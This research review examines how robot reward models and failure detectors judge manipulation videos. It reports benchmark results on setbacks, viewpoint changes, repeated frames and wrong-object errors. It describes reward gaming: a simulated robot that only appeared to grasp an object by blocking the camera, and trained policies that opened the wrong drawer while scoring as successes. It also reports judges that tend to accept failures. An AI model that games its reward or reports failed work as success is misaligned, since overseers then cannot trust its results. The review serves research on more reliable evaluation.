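In most test videos, time, motion and the state of the task advance together. Liang and colleagues built their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, around executions in which they diverge. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, with five kinds of robot and up to three cameras. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures occurred naturally.

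For each task, annotators wrote down which conditions earn credit and when the robot loses that credit. They went through the video of every execution frame by frame and marked each completion, failed attempt and loss. A program then turned the marks into a reference score over time. The researchers assembled four contrast suites from these videos, each comparing cases that share a cue but deserve different judgments.

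| Suite | Shared cue | Example | Correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | Motion that looks like the task | Wiping with an empty gripper | Higher score only if the surface gets clean |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | A competent grasp, carry and release | Putting a product in the wrong basket | Higher score only if the instruction is met |
| Persistence/Reversal | A condition the robot achieved | Knocking a shelved book down again | Score falls when the condition is lost |
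| Visibility | The same execution | A wrist camera that misses the placement | Abstain or become less certain |

The 27 evaluators were 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose VLMs and one model that chooses between fixed answers. The researchers queried the VLMs in two ways. In a sequence query, they showed the VLM all the frames in order, one per second, and asked for a completion percentage for each. In a pair query, they showed it two consecutive frames and asked whether the later one was closer to or further from completion.

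The main test of the moment-by-moment scores checks whether the model's score moves in the same direction as the reference in each one-second step where the reference changes. The reference falls in 1,702 of these 17,381 steps. Precision ($P$) is the share of predicted falls that are real, and recall ($R$) is the share of real falls that the model predicts. Their harmonic mean, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, is high only if both are high.

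Two controls show what a model can achieve without using the video. A clock has a VOC of 1.000, higher than any model tested, but it never predicts a fall, so its F1 for falls is 0. It also gives every execution the same final score, so it can't rank them. The other control always answers "rising". About 90% of the steps do rise, so its F1 for rises is about 0.95, and its macro-F1 (the average of its F1 for rises and falls) is 0.474. Half of the 18 specialised models tested with a single camera had a lower macro-F1.

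### Final scores that are good enough for filtering

The best models judged whole executions well. Liang and colleagues tested this on 28 tasks where some executions got further than others. The execution with the highest final score was the most complete one in 85% of cases for the VLM GPT-6.1 Sol and 75% for Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model, compared with 44% for a random choice.

Final scores also worked as a filter for choosing training data. Of all executions, 47% were fully completed. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring 10%, the completion rate rose to 100% for Robometer and 93% for RoboReward. The table compares these completion rates with the models' VOC and their response to falls. The results for GPT-6.1 Sol use sequence queries.

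| Model | VOC | Falling precision | Falling recall | Falling F1 | Completed executions in top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 | 93% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 | 100% |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 | 90% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 | 87% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (4B) | 0.598 | 0.158 | 0.518 | 0.242 | 50% |
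| ProcVLM-2B | 0.382 | 0.128 | 0.465 | 0.201 | 45% |
| Clock | 1.000 | – | 0 | 0 | – |

RoboReward detected fewer than one fall in twenty but was still an excellent filter of failed recordings, while Robo-Dopamine 2.0 detected half of the falls and filtered little better than chance. A filter uses one number per execution, so changes in the score during the execution don't matter. A team that wants to discard failed recordings can therefore use a model whose moment-by-moment scores would make a poor reward. However, the recordings in this test came from policies that had not been trained with these scores as a reward.

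Some models often gave high final scores to failed executions. The researchers took 34 failed executions from the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites and counted how many received a final score at least as high as the median for completed executions of the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 72% for VLAC-8B, another specialised model. It was half for VLAC-Cut, which had the best falling F1 (0.272) of the specialised models with a single camera.

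### Most setbacks leave no clear trace in the score

Robometer's recall of 0.263 means that its score fell in about a quarter of the steps where the task went backwards. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest falling F1 of any evaluator, 0.366. About three quarters of the falls it reported were real, but it missed three quarters of the steps where the task went backwards. Many specialised models instead had scores that fluctuated so much that most of the falls were spurious. The median specialised model reported a fall in 25% of the steps where the task advanced.

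These figures make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Half of the 1,702 falls in the reference score come at the end of a failed attempt, when the reference withdraws the temporary credit it gave the robot for trying. A model that gives no credit until the robot has finished the step isn't wrong about the physical state of the task, but the test counts its unchanged score as an error.

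The 704 falls that follow a drop or a failed release are a fairer test. With sequence queries, the VLMs detected between 12% and 39% of them. Only 66 falls involve the loss of something the robot had already achieved, and they come from seven executions. Robometer detected 55% of these, Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B 68%, VLAC-Cut 15% and RoboReward none. Some models can evidently respond to a conspicuous loss, but seven executions are too few to rank them.

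Liang and colleagues also correlated each evaluator's output with elapsed time and with the reference, using 131 executions that included a setback or ended unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the output correlated more strongly with time than with the reference in most of these executions. This happened in 75% of executions for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. But the two correlations typically differed by at most 0.05, so this is modest evidence that the evaluators rely on elapsed time itself. A coarse scale can also keep a score from falling. RoboReward has only five grades, and its output stayed the same in 73% of the steps.

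The benchmark included GVL, run on a newer VLM, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Shuffling the frames raised falling recall from 0.196 to 0.422 but lowered precision from 0.688 to 0.167, so falling F1 was lower with shuffling (0.240) than without (0.305). The prompt for the ordered frames included an instruction not to force the scores to rise, which may have provided some of the benefit that the older model got from shuffling. Pair queries gave the best balance of precision and recall for this VLM, with a falling F1 of 0.329.

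In one execution from the Liang study, models responded differently to the same setback. A robot was told to put the books back on a shelf. After several failed attempts and some success, it swept the shelf and the shelved book off the table 19.6 seconds into the video, and the reference score dropped to 0. Of the nine models whose scores the study plotted, five fell to 0.05 or below. Flora-Rewarder stayed near 0.5, while VLAC-Cut and another specialised model, PRIMO-R1, ended higher than before the shelf fell.

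If a policy were rewarded with the final score, PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut would have given it a higher reward for wrecking the shelf than for stopping a few seconds earlier. The three models whose scores did not collapse all have a far higher VOC than the older Robo-Dopamine model (0.324), whose score did, so an engineer relying on VOC would have chosen the wrong model for this execution. The researchers picked this execution because it contained many reversals, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often models detect such an event.

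### Wrong places and hidden views

Unlike a dropped object, a product that the robot lowers neatly into the wrong basket looks like progress, and only a comparison with the instruction reveals the error. The reference score falls after 54 such placements. The VLMs detected between 4% and 35% of them with pair queries and at most 6% with sequence queries. The same VLMs predict a fall almost as often at any moment, so they showed almost no specific response to the error. Robometer predicted a fall 19 percentage points more often than usual, but no specialised model detected more than half of the errors. In one example, Claude Opus 5.5 raised its score to full completion after the robot had released the product into the wrong basket.

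Some of this is the grounding failure described at the start, and it cannot be separated from an attraction to task-like motion using these numbers. The effect of motion is clearer in 922 steps where the robot completed an action that did not improve the state of the task. With pair queries, three of the best VLMs reported progress 9 to 10 percentage points more often in these steps than when nothing had been accomplished, which is a real but moderate effect. In a video from the Action–Effect suite, a robot goes through the motions of watering a plant without watering it, and six of nine models kept or raised their scores afterwards.

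The Visibility suite holds the execution fixed and changes the camera. When the decisive part of the scene was hidden, macro-F1 fell for 24 of 26 evaluators, by at most 0.129. In 22 videos where the camera showed nothing of the task, six of the seven VLMs still reported progress in 55% to 99% of the steps when given pair queries.

The pair prompt allowed only the answers "closer" and "further", so a VLM that guessed at random would have reported progress about half the time. The figures near 99% still show a strong default towards reporting progress. Flora-Rewarder and two other specialised models could leave their scores unchanged, and they reported progress in 60% to 66% of the steps. With sequence queries, the VLMs kept their scores almost constant. This is the more sensible response to an empty view, but the direction test counts it as an error because the task was advancing out of sight.

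Withholding credit can also produce wrong scores. In one successful execution, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from a wrist camera. The wrist camera could not see the placement, which is enough to explain the low score.

### Repeated frames and missing history

An image can show the whole scene without showing what happened earlier. Suppose a robot has to press a button eight times. The image after the second press looks the same as the image after the seventh, although progress has risen from 2/8 to 7/8. *TimeRewarder* describes a similar case in which a hand reaches towards a drawer and later withdraws from it. A frame from the reach is identical to one from the withdrawal, but four steps remain at the first and one at the second, so a model that sees only single frames learns to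 predict the average, 2.5 steps.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressCompass*, turn this into a lower bound on error. If two identical frames have true progress $p_u$ and $p_v$, a model that sees only the current frame must give both the same score $x$. Since

$$|x - p_u| + |x - p_v| \ge |p_u - p_v|,$$

the average error on the pair is at least half the gap between them. For eight identical frames with progress 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1, the best single answer is 0.5625, and its average error is 0.25.

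The bound does not apply to models that receive the whole video, but *ProgressCompass* found that these often fail too. Its benchmark has 120 recordings of 24 tasks chosen so that progress depends on earlier events. Five reward models had average errors between 15.6 and 31.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. On the button task, the score levelled off while true progress rose in eight steps.

The researchers then split each recording by hand into its subtasks and gave the models the instruction for the current subtask, such as which block to return to which mat. Errors fell by 77% to 82%. Much of this drop came from how the estimates were calculated. The researchers also started each estimate from the true starting point of its subtask, so a model that misjudged one press out of eight could be wrong by at most an eighth of the scale. When each subtask instead started from the model's own previous estimate,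 errors fell by 7% to 70%. The models could often judge a single step but could not keep track of how many steps were complete.

The ProgressCompass system supplies the missing information automatically. One VLM states the current step, Robometer scores it, and another VLM checks whether the robot has finished before the system moves on. This cut Robometer's average error from 25.4 to 9.3 without retraining it. When the researchers cut videos short before the task was complete, the system's scores deviated from the correct score by an average of 7.3, compared with 32.7 for Robometer alone and 50.3 for TOPReward, which uses the probability that a VLM gives to the task being complete. A model that treats the last frame of a video as the end of the task would make this mistake, but so would one that judged the visible actions correctly and lost count of them. The test had only 15 altered examples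 across three kinds of mismatch.

In repetitive tasks, elapsed time is a shortcut but also a fairly good substitute for memory. If the eight presses are evenly spaced, elapsed time gives the right count, and a model that has learned to ignore time may do worse than one that has not. Shuffling the frames makes counting harder still, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that wiping and stirring may be difficult to judge by frame order. *RoboValue* includes a separate VOC test on recordings with repeated scenes, but cautions that a high score does not prove a model uses the history, because time and progress still rise together. To show whether a model is counting or only tracking time, the recordings need uneven gaps, such as two quick presses followed by a long pause.

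## Camera, lighting, background and outcomes out of view

A closed drawer looks different when the camera moves across the room or somebody closes the blinds. If both pictures show enough to judge the task, a reward model should score them about equally, and a large difference points to a spurious cue. If the drawer is out of view in one picture, a different score may be reasonable because the model has less evidence. Moving the camera in a test can change irrelevant visual details, remove evidence needed to judge the task, or both.

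### One vector for the whole picture

Similarity rewards are especially exposed to such changes. The encoder compresses the entire image, including the wall, the table and the shadows, into a single vector $e_o$, and the reward is the cosine of its angle with the instruction's vector $e_l$:

$$r = \frac{\langle e_l, e_o\rangle}{\|e_l\|\,\|e_o\|}.$$

This formula uses the whole image vector, including the parts that don't describe the drawer, so a change in the scene can lower the reward even if it has nothing to do with the instruction. Suppose the image vector has a component of 0.30 in the direction of the instruction and 1.00 at right angles to it, which gives a reward of 0.287. If the robot's progress then raises the first component to 0.33, but a new shadow raises the second to 1.20, the reward falls to 0.265.

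In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in CLIP, a widely used pair of image and text encoders. They took pictures of five simulated tasks from three camera positions and plotted the image vectors in two dimensions, where the vectors grouped by camera position rather than by task. They then replayed a competent execution, switching between cameras at random every five steps. The reward from the original encoder swung sharply, although the robot's motion was the same as before. Zhou and colleagues show this result only in a graph and don't report the size of the swings.

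To fix this, MARVL trains one encoder for the scene and another for the viewpoint. A decoder must redraw a scene as a particular camera would show it, using a scene code from another camera's picture of that scene and a viewpoint code from that camera's picture of a different scene. It can succeed only if the scene code describes the robot and objects and the viewpoint code describes the camera. After training on 500 simulated images, MARVL discards the viewpoint encoder and computes the reward from the scene code. In the camera-switching test, this reward stayed steady across switches and followed the robot's progress.

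MARVL also filters the image vector. If $d$ is the difference between the vectors for the goal picture and the starting picture, the filter keeps movement along $d$ and multiplies movement at right angles to it by $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, that movement shrinks to a tenth of its size. The filter cannot remove a visual change that lies along $d$. If the goal picture was brighter than the starting picture, for example, brightening the room would still look like progress.

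On two tasks, policies trained with the MARVL reward reached high success rates from each of three camera positions. These policies received the simulator's record of the scene instead of images, so the camera could affect them only through the reward. Policies did worse without the encoder training, which suggests that sensitivity to the camera harms them. All of this evidence comes from simulation.

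### Separating the task from its appearance

Li and colleagues use the written instruction to decide which visual information to keep. Their system, DiTaR, takes a clip of five frames, which an existing video encoder compresses into an earlier part $V_0$ and a later part $V_1$. A network summarises the clip in a small code $z^{\text{irr}}$. A decoder $D$ then reconstructs the later part from the earlier part, this code and the instruction $e_\ell$:

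$$\hat V_1 = V_0 + D(V_0, z^{\text{irr}}, e_\ell).$$

The instruction already tells the decoder that, say, a drawer is closing. The code has little capacity, so training pushes it to carry whatever else the decoder needs. The researchers then freeze both networks, take the instruction away from the decoder, and train a second code to replace it:

$$\hat V_1 = V_0 + D(V_0, z^{\text{irr}}, z^{\text{rel}}).$$

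The second code can reduce the reconstruction error only by supplying from the video what the instruction supplied before. Another model learns from videos how $z^{\text{rel}}$ normally develops during a task. If its prediction error at time $t$ is $e_t$, the reward is

$$r_t = \exp(-e_t) - \exp(-e_{t-4}),$$

which is positive when the execution has come to fit the learned pattern better than it did four steps earlier.

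This method sorts information by whether the instruction helps to predict it, which can differ from whether it matters for success. "Put the peg in the hole" describes the general motion but not the last two millimetres, so a detail that decides success could end up in the wrong code. The prediction model also receives the preceding frames unfiltered, so the camera and lighting could still affect the reward.

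Li and colleagues altered videos of expert demonstrations and measured how much the reward changed. They compared DiTaR with ReWiND, the progress model trained on reversed videos, and with two rewards based on video generators. VIPER rewards frames to which a video-prediction model assigns high probability, and Diffusion Reward uses the uncertainty of a diffusion model.

| Change | Videos | DiTaR | Diffusion Reward | VIPER | ReWiND |
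|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | Simulated | 24.3% | 42.8% | 44.6% | 59.5% |
| | Real | 4.2% | 32.3% | 10.2% | 60.8% |
| Camera turned by 8° | Simulated | 28.3% | 44.7% | 40.9% | 55.0% |
| | Real | 4.3% | 34.7% | 16.1% | 30.0% |
| Strong lighting change | Simulated | 19.4% | 39.3% | 49.7% | 30.1% |
| | Real | 1.6% | 21.0% | 29.5% | 10.2% |

DiTaR's reward changed least in every row, but it still moved by 19% to 28% on the simulated videos. In a separate simulated test, the researchers scored the same executions from a second camera. The aggregate change was 3.2% for DiTaR and 18.5% for ReWiND, the only other model tested. The largest change came from one video of a robot pressing a button, where zooming the camera in by a quarter changed VIPER's mean reward by 314.1%. The same zoom changed the mean reward by 33.5% for Diffusion Reward, 42.2% for ReWiND and 1.4% for DiTaR.

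These percentages depend on where each reward has its zero. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is a 100% change and a rise from 10.1 to 10.2 is a 1% change, but a policy choosing between executions of equal length would respond to both the same way. Comparisons between models are therefore rough, and a figure like 314.1% is a poor measure of harm to a policy. In the zoom example, ReWiND's reward shifted downwards but still rose as the robot approached the button.

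A more useful comparison is with how the same model responds to something that should matter, such as the order of frames. When Li and colleagues scrambled the frames in three different ways, DiTaR's reward fell by 19% to 29% on simulated videos and by 3% to 7% on real ones, about as much as it changed with a new camera angle. On simulated videos, the visual changes moved VIPER's reward four to ten times as far as scrambling did. DiTaR is better by this measure, but still quite sensitive to the camera. Scrambled frames are only a stand-in for failure, and a comparison with real failed attempts would be more informative.

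It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from separating the two codes. Real robot videos from three large and varied collections made up 95% of DiTaR's training data, while the other models learned from expert videos of the test tasks. That variety alone could make a model less sensitive to the camera. When the researchers replaced the task code with an ordinary compressed one, average policy success on 12 tasks fell from 94.3% to 67.2%. This supports separating the codes to train policies, but the researchers did not repeat the camera and lighting tests with the ordinary code.

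The evidence on backgrounds is more indirect. Li and colleagues found groups of clips that had very similar task codes and showed the same kind of action, such as placing an object, in different rooms and with different robots. They selected the groups for their similarity, so we can't infer from these examples how often a new background changes the code. Backgrounds can also contain something that resembles the goal. In a case discussed later, cups that were already stacked raised a robot's reward.

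### Telling the model where the camera is

Another approach gives the reward model the camera's position instead of training it to ignore the view. A gripper moving towards a cup crosses the picture when seen from the side, but hardly moves when seen from behind. A model given the viewing direction could in principle interpret both pictures correctly.

Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyviewMeter*, add this information to Robometer. Each small patch of an image corresponds to a line from the camera into the room. If $c$ is the camera's position and $d$ the direction of the line, the model receives the six numbers in

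$$r = (d,\; c \times d).$$

The second part, a cross product, records the line's position as well as its direction. The lines can also help to combine views from two cameras. For two lines $(d_1, m_1)$ and $(d_2, m_2)$, the quantity $d_1 \cdot m_2 + m_1 \cdot d_2$ is zero only if the lines meet or are parallel. If it is not zero, the two patches cannot show the same point. A value of zero does not prove that they do, because an object may block one of the lines.

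When the camera's field of view changed in a cube-picking task with one camera, adding the lines cut the error in estimated progress by about 21% compared with fine-tuning on images alone. The reduction was larger with two cameras, whose frames the system processes together so that it can use each to interpret the other. The table gives the average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two simulated tasks. The first two error columns are for Robometer fine-tuned on images alone.

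| Task | Direction of test camera | One camera | Two cameras, scores averaged | AnyviewMeter, two cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push cube | Within training range | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| | Far outside it | 0.163 | 0.111 | 0.043 |
| Stack cube | Within training range | 0.140 | 0.145 | 0.046 |
| | Far outside it | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.045 |

Moving the camera more than doubled the one-camera model's error on the pushing task but made no real difference on the stacking task. Averaging the scores from two cameras did not help on the stacking task. If the gap between two cubes is visible from only one camera, averaging mixes a correct score with a wrong one, while processing both views together can make use of the better view.

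Unlike the averaged version, the two-camera version processes the views jointly and is given the camera positions, so the table does not show how much the geometry alone helps. The second camera also never moved, which gave the model a dependable view. Tu and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, so the approach requires local data as well as calibrated cameras.

### Glare, a tint and a black box

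*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on comparing the robot's behaviour with one successful demonstration. A network compares the last few frames with every short clip in the demonstration and finds the best match. If that match is 60% of the way through, estimated progress is 0.6. The estimate changes only if the match is strong enough and further along than any earlier one, and the robot earns a reward each time the estimate rises. A picture too corrupted to match anything should therefore leave the estimate unchanged.

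To test the model's robustness, Yang and colleagues made four altered copies of a video of a robot successfully folding a shirt. One copy had white spots and halos that imitated glare, one had a green tint, one had a black box over part of the image, and one was distorted to imitate a tilted camera. In each case, estimated progress still followed a nearly straight line from start to finish.

This is evidence of robustness, but all four copies came from a single run, and the results are again presented as a graph without error figures. Training had already included random colour changes and cropping, so the tint was not entirely new to the model. RARM's progress rule also prevents the estimate from falling, which makes a smooth rising curve easier to obtain.

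The execution was also a success, so the test could show only whether visual changes reduce deserved reward, not whether glare or a black box can make a failed fold look complete, which is the more serious error in a reward. In a separate comparison of one successful and one failed fold, without visual changes, the failure earned half as much reward as the success. Without the requirement for a strong match, the failure earned 1.89 times as much. An obvious next test would be to apply the glare and the black box to the failed fold.

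Some other results are consistent with the shirt test. The same model, RARM, supported training on four real tasks in which lighting, object positions and background clutter varied. In simulation, it also worked when the demonstration showed an object with a different colour, shape and texture. But Yang and colleagues warn that it may become less reliable when the viewpoint or scene changes greatly.

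### When a changed verdict is only noise

Similarly, engineers decide which screenshots the judges of software agents receive. Sun and colleagues showed the judges the last three screenshots instead of the last five, or the first one and the last two. They also tried removing the red marker that indicates where the agent clicked. Each change flipped 5% to 7% of the verdicts, or roughly 50 to 70 of 1,019, but accuracy hardly changed because the corrections and new mistakes nearly cancelled out.

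Those cases do not show that the marker or the choice of screenshots is a spurious cue. When the researchers ran the same judge again on exactly the same input, 6% to 9% of the verdicts flipped, so the visual changes had no more effect than repetition. The comparison is not exact, because the repeated runs used random sampling, while the main experiment always took the model's most probable output. Ordinary variation in the main experiment may have been smaller, so the visual changes could account for some of its flips.

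A clearer test would be to run both versions of the input several times with the same settings and count how many verdicts flip in each direction. If 60 verdicts change and 30 go each way, noise is a good explanation. If 55 of the 60 change from "fail" to "success", the alteration has made the judge more lenient. This shift could fail to show up in accuracy, because extra leniency corrects wrongly rejected successes while adding wrongly accepted failures.

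Noise still matters when the verdicts are used as rewards. A benchmark averages over the flips, but in training each verdict labels one execution, so a wrong label rewards the wrong behaviour, whatever caused the error.

### When the picture does not settle the outcome

A camera maps every point along a line of sight to the same pixel, so a single picture can leave distance ambiguous. In 2017, OpenAI described a well-known consequence in *Learning from Human Preferences*, a post about training a reward model on people's choices between short video clips. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object.

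The error in this case began with the human evaluators, who approved clips that only looked like grasping, rather than with a shortcut in a neural network. A reward model that reproduced their choices perfectly would have rewarded the same illusion, and more labels from the same camera would not have helped. The researchers supplied some of the missing evidence by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

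Judges of computer-use agents can lack evidence about earlier events. On a separate benchmark of desktop tasks, Sun and colleagues found that judges' accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57 once a recording exceeded 16 steps, while the share of failures they accepted rose from 0.20 to 0.37. Sun and colleagues attribute this to judges seeing only the last five screenshots, which cannot confirm that an agent completed a long task. This is probably part of the reason, since a file saved to the wrong folder at step 10 may leave no sign at step 40. But long tasks are also harder in other ways, and giving judges up to 16 screenshots on the main benchmark produced no consistent improvement.

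*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) provides the broadest evidence about robots. The researchers collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources and tested 13 detectors on judging whether each one succeeded. Twelve of the sources recorded real robots, and three quarters of the failures happened naturally. The best detector, the general-purpose VLM Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance.

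Detectors' scores depended heavily on what they had to detect. The best score on one source of household tasks was 0.95. On a source of assembly tasks, where success depends on parts making the right contact, no detector scored above 0.60 and the average was 0.52. A peg that stops just short of its final position looks almost the same as a fully inserted one, and it can be hard to see whether a closed gripper is touching the part.

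These low scores do not prove that the recordings lack the necessary evidence. The contact may be visible but occupy only a few dozen pixels, or the detector may not know what a correctly assembled part looks like. The evidence may usually be there, since at least one of the three best detectors gave the right answer for every attempt except 134. Some of those right answers could be luck, though, because three detectors independently guessing yes or no would all be wrong only one time in eight. A better check would be to have people judge the same videos without access to the recorded outcome.

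Navasardyan and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B's reasoning tended to end in a verdict of success when the evidence was ambiguous. Longer reasoning didn't correct this, and wrong answers came with longer explanations than right ones. They analysed reasoning from only this model, so the mechanism may differ in others. Two specialised detectors had the opposite bias and classified almost everything as a failure.

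A model trained mostly on successful demonstrations can be expected to favour success. If an image is equally likely after a success and a failure, it gives the model no reason to move away from the more common answer. Judges of software agents also favour success. Across 27 VLMs, Sun and colleagues counted about three wrongly accepted failures for every wrongly rejected success. A similar default appeared in RRM-Bench-1K when the task was entirely out of the camera's view. Neither RRM-Bench-1K nor *FailBench* allowed models to answer "cannot tell".

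### Failures that show how they were made

Training a VLM specifically to detect robot failures did not solve the problem. Navasardyan and colleagues could compare five specialised detectors with their base models, and all five did worse. Every specialised detector also scored below all the general-purpose VLMs except the smallest.

One likely reason is how researchers obtain examples of failure. Natural failures are scarce, so many datasets use altered recordings of successes, staged mistakes, or successful videos paired with instructions they do not fulfil. The procedure determines the label, so if it leaves a visible trace, such as an abrupt reversal where somebody edited the motion, a detector can learn to recognise the trace. It will then do well on new failures made the same way but may miss natural ones, such as a part slipping. The X-ray model that distinguished real images from synthetic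 ones almost perfectly shows how easily a network can learn such differences.

The scores of Guardian, a specialised detector, fit this explanation. It scored 0.85, the highest of any detector, on failures from its own developers' dataset that were made by editing successful recordings. It scored 0.74 on natural failures from the same developers, but averaged only about 0.60 on the other 11 sources for which balanced accuracy can be calculated. The drop is good evidence that results from a detector's own project can overstate its reliability, but the cause is unclear. Guardian may have learned to recognise traces of editing, or it may have been more familiar with those robots and tasks. Another specialised detector, RoboFAC-7B, scored 0.53 even on its own project's dataset.

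Constructed failures are still useful for controlled tests because the researcher knows exactly what changed. To test whether a detector relies on traces of the editing, a researcher could edit successful recordings in the same way but leave the outcome intact. If the detector classifies these recordings as failures, it has learned to respond to the editing. Testing on natural failures from several laboratories provides an independent check.

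### A closer look at the evidence

Navasardyan and colleagues also tried to make the decisive part of the picture easier to see. They gave Gemini 3 Flash four frames and the instruction, and asked it to draw a rectangle around the area that would show whether the attempt had succeeded. The model was not told the outcome, so the rectangle could not reveal it. They then cropped the video to that area and asked the same model to judge the attempt. They did not crop videos from moving cameras, such as those on the robot's wrist.

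Average balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points (the mean of the 13 individual gains is 2.346). The paper's abstract gives 2.4, which matches the difference between the rounded averages of 0.773 and 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.0015$).

The effect of cropping varied widely between sources. Accuracy rose by 10.7 points on one simulated source and by 7.0 points on a collection of real policy tests, but fell by 4.5 points on a source of bin-picking tasks. Cropping helped most in wide shots where the decisive object was small. It removes distracting scenery but also lets the model see the remaining area in more detail, so a gain does not show that the background was a spurious cue.

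On the assembly tasks, accuracy rose only from 0.567 to 0.591, so a larger picture of the contact was seldom enough. Four of the benchmark's sources also recorded force or sound, which could help distinguish a part that has clicked into place from one resting just above its slot. The detectors received only images and the instruction, so the experiment does not show how much those signals would help.

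## How policy training amplifies a wrong visual score

A reward model that accepts some failures can still be useful for filtering finished recordings. During policy training, however, each failure it accepts makes the policy more likely to fail in the same way again.

The Robometer paper counts such errors on a real robot arm. Liang and colleagues started with a general-purpose policy that succeeded in 20% of attempts to move a bowl from a dish rack onto a cluttered table. They then spent about 40 minutes training a second network to steer it, using only the reward model's output to determine when an attempt had succeeded. With RoboReward, 6 success labels were correct and 45 were wrong, often because the robot was handling some other object. With Robometer, all 18 success labels were correct.

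Training with RoboReward still more than doubled the success rate, to 55%, even though nearly nine in ten of its success verdicts during the run were wrong. The success rate with Robometer reached 85%. A rising success rate is therefore weak evidence that a reward is sound. On a longer task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then add the lid. RoboReward often accepted corn that had landed near the pot. The success rate stayed at 20%, and the trained policy often dropped the corn in other parts of the dish rack.

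The two counts are not perfectly comparable, because each model scored the attempts of the policy it was training. RoboReward's early errors may have led its policy to produce more of the kinds of attempts that RoboReward scored incorrectly.

Robometer's training may explain part of its advantage. Its training data included videos paired with instructions for other tasks, with their progress labelled as 0. When Robometer later chose which of two executions matched an instruction, it was right 97.6% of the time. But different tasks often involve different actions or kinds of object, so this test is weak evidence that Robometer can tell apart two similar objects in the same scene.

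### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues tested Robometer on that harder distinction and found the same kind of error. In their simulated task, a robot is instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An execution succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. An execution that misses this threshold counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. These labels come from the simulator's record, which the reward model never receives.

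The initial policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it with several rewards, using 5,040 attempts per training run. As a control, they used a ground-truth reward based on how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
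|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Ground truth | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The published recipe adds up predicted progress at every step and uses the 0.6 success threshold. In a related set of drawer executions, 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold.

The difference between Robometer and the ground truth is very unlikely to be chance. Luo and colleagues later added three runs per reward, and all eight Robometer runs increased wrong-object failures more than any of the eight control runs did. Training moved the policies about equally far from the initial policy under both rewards, so the amount of change does not explain why the Robometer policies did worse.

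An engineer who tracked only success would have seen it rise from 17% to 27% and had no reason to stop training. But across the eight Robometer runs, about half of that gain came from flawed executions, in which the robot opened the upper drawer as well as the middle one. With the ground-truth reward, the share was about a quarter.

Another experiment used a different cabinet layout and a policy already partly trained with both reward models. Further training with Robometer raised wrong-object failures by 3.8 points, while training with a ground-truth reward lowered them by 1.6, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. When the robot was run from the same starting conditions before and after training, 302 attempts that had failed in some other way became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 went from success to wrong-object failure, and 50 went the other way. Training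 had mostly replaced attempts that achieved little with attempts that opened a drawer, and the reward did little to favour the correct drawer.

The researchers also ran policies from the first experiment on a physical robot arm, at a cabinet built to match the simulated one. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials. That rate was 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after ground-truth training. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with ground truth. The 95% interval for the difference in wrong-drawer rates between the two trained policies runs from about 4 to 25 points, so the rate was clearly higher after Robometer training, though by an uncertain amount.

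All of this training was in simulation, so the trials show that the learned behaviour transfers to a real robot. To test whether real images cause the same scoring error, Luo and colleagues gave Robometer the videos of the initial policy's trials. Wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials. There were only 10 wrong-object failures and 13 successes, but the result suggests that training on real images would have the same problem.

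### Why the accuracy figure looked good

Before training, Robometer had seemed accurate on this task, with the overall AUROC of 0.850 given earlier. The initial policy's 424 failures consisted of 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, and the overall figure $A$ is an exact weighted average of the AUROC against wrong-object failures, $A_W$, and the AUROC against other failures, $A_N$:

$$A = \lambda A_W + (1-\lambda)A_N, \qquad \lambda = \frac{72}{424} \approx 0.17.$$

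With $A_W = 0.539$, the AUROC against the other failures must be $(0.850 - 0.17 \times 0.539)/0.83$, or about 0.91, and the measured value was 0.914.

The formula also shows that the overall figure, $A$, is a poor measure of how Robometer ranked wrong-object failures. $A$ would still have been about 0.76 if Robometer had ranked every such failure above every success, and about 0.93 if it had ranked them all below. This is the same hidden stratification as in the chest-drain study, and here training made the hidden group larger.

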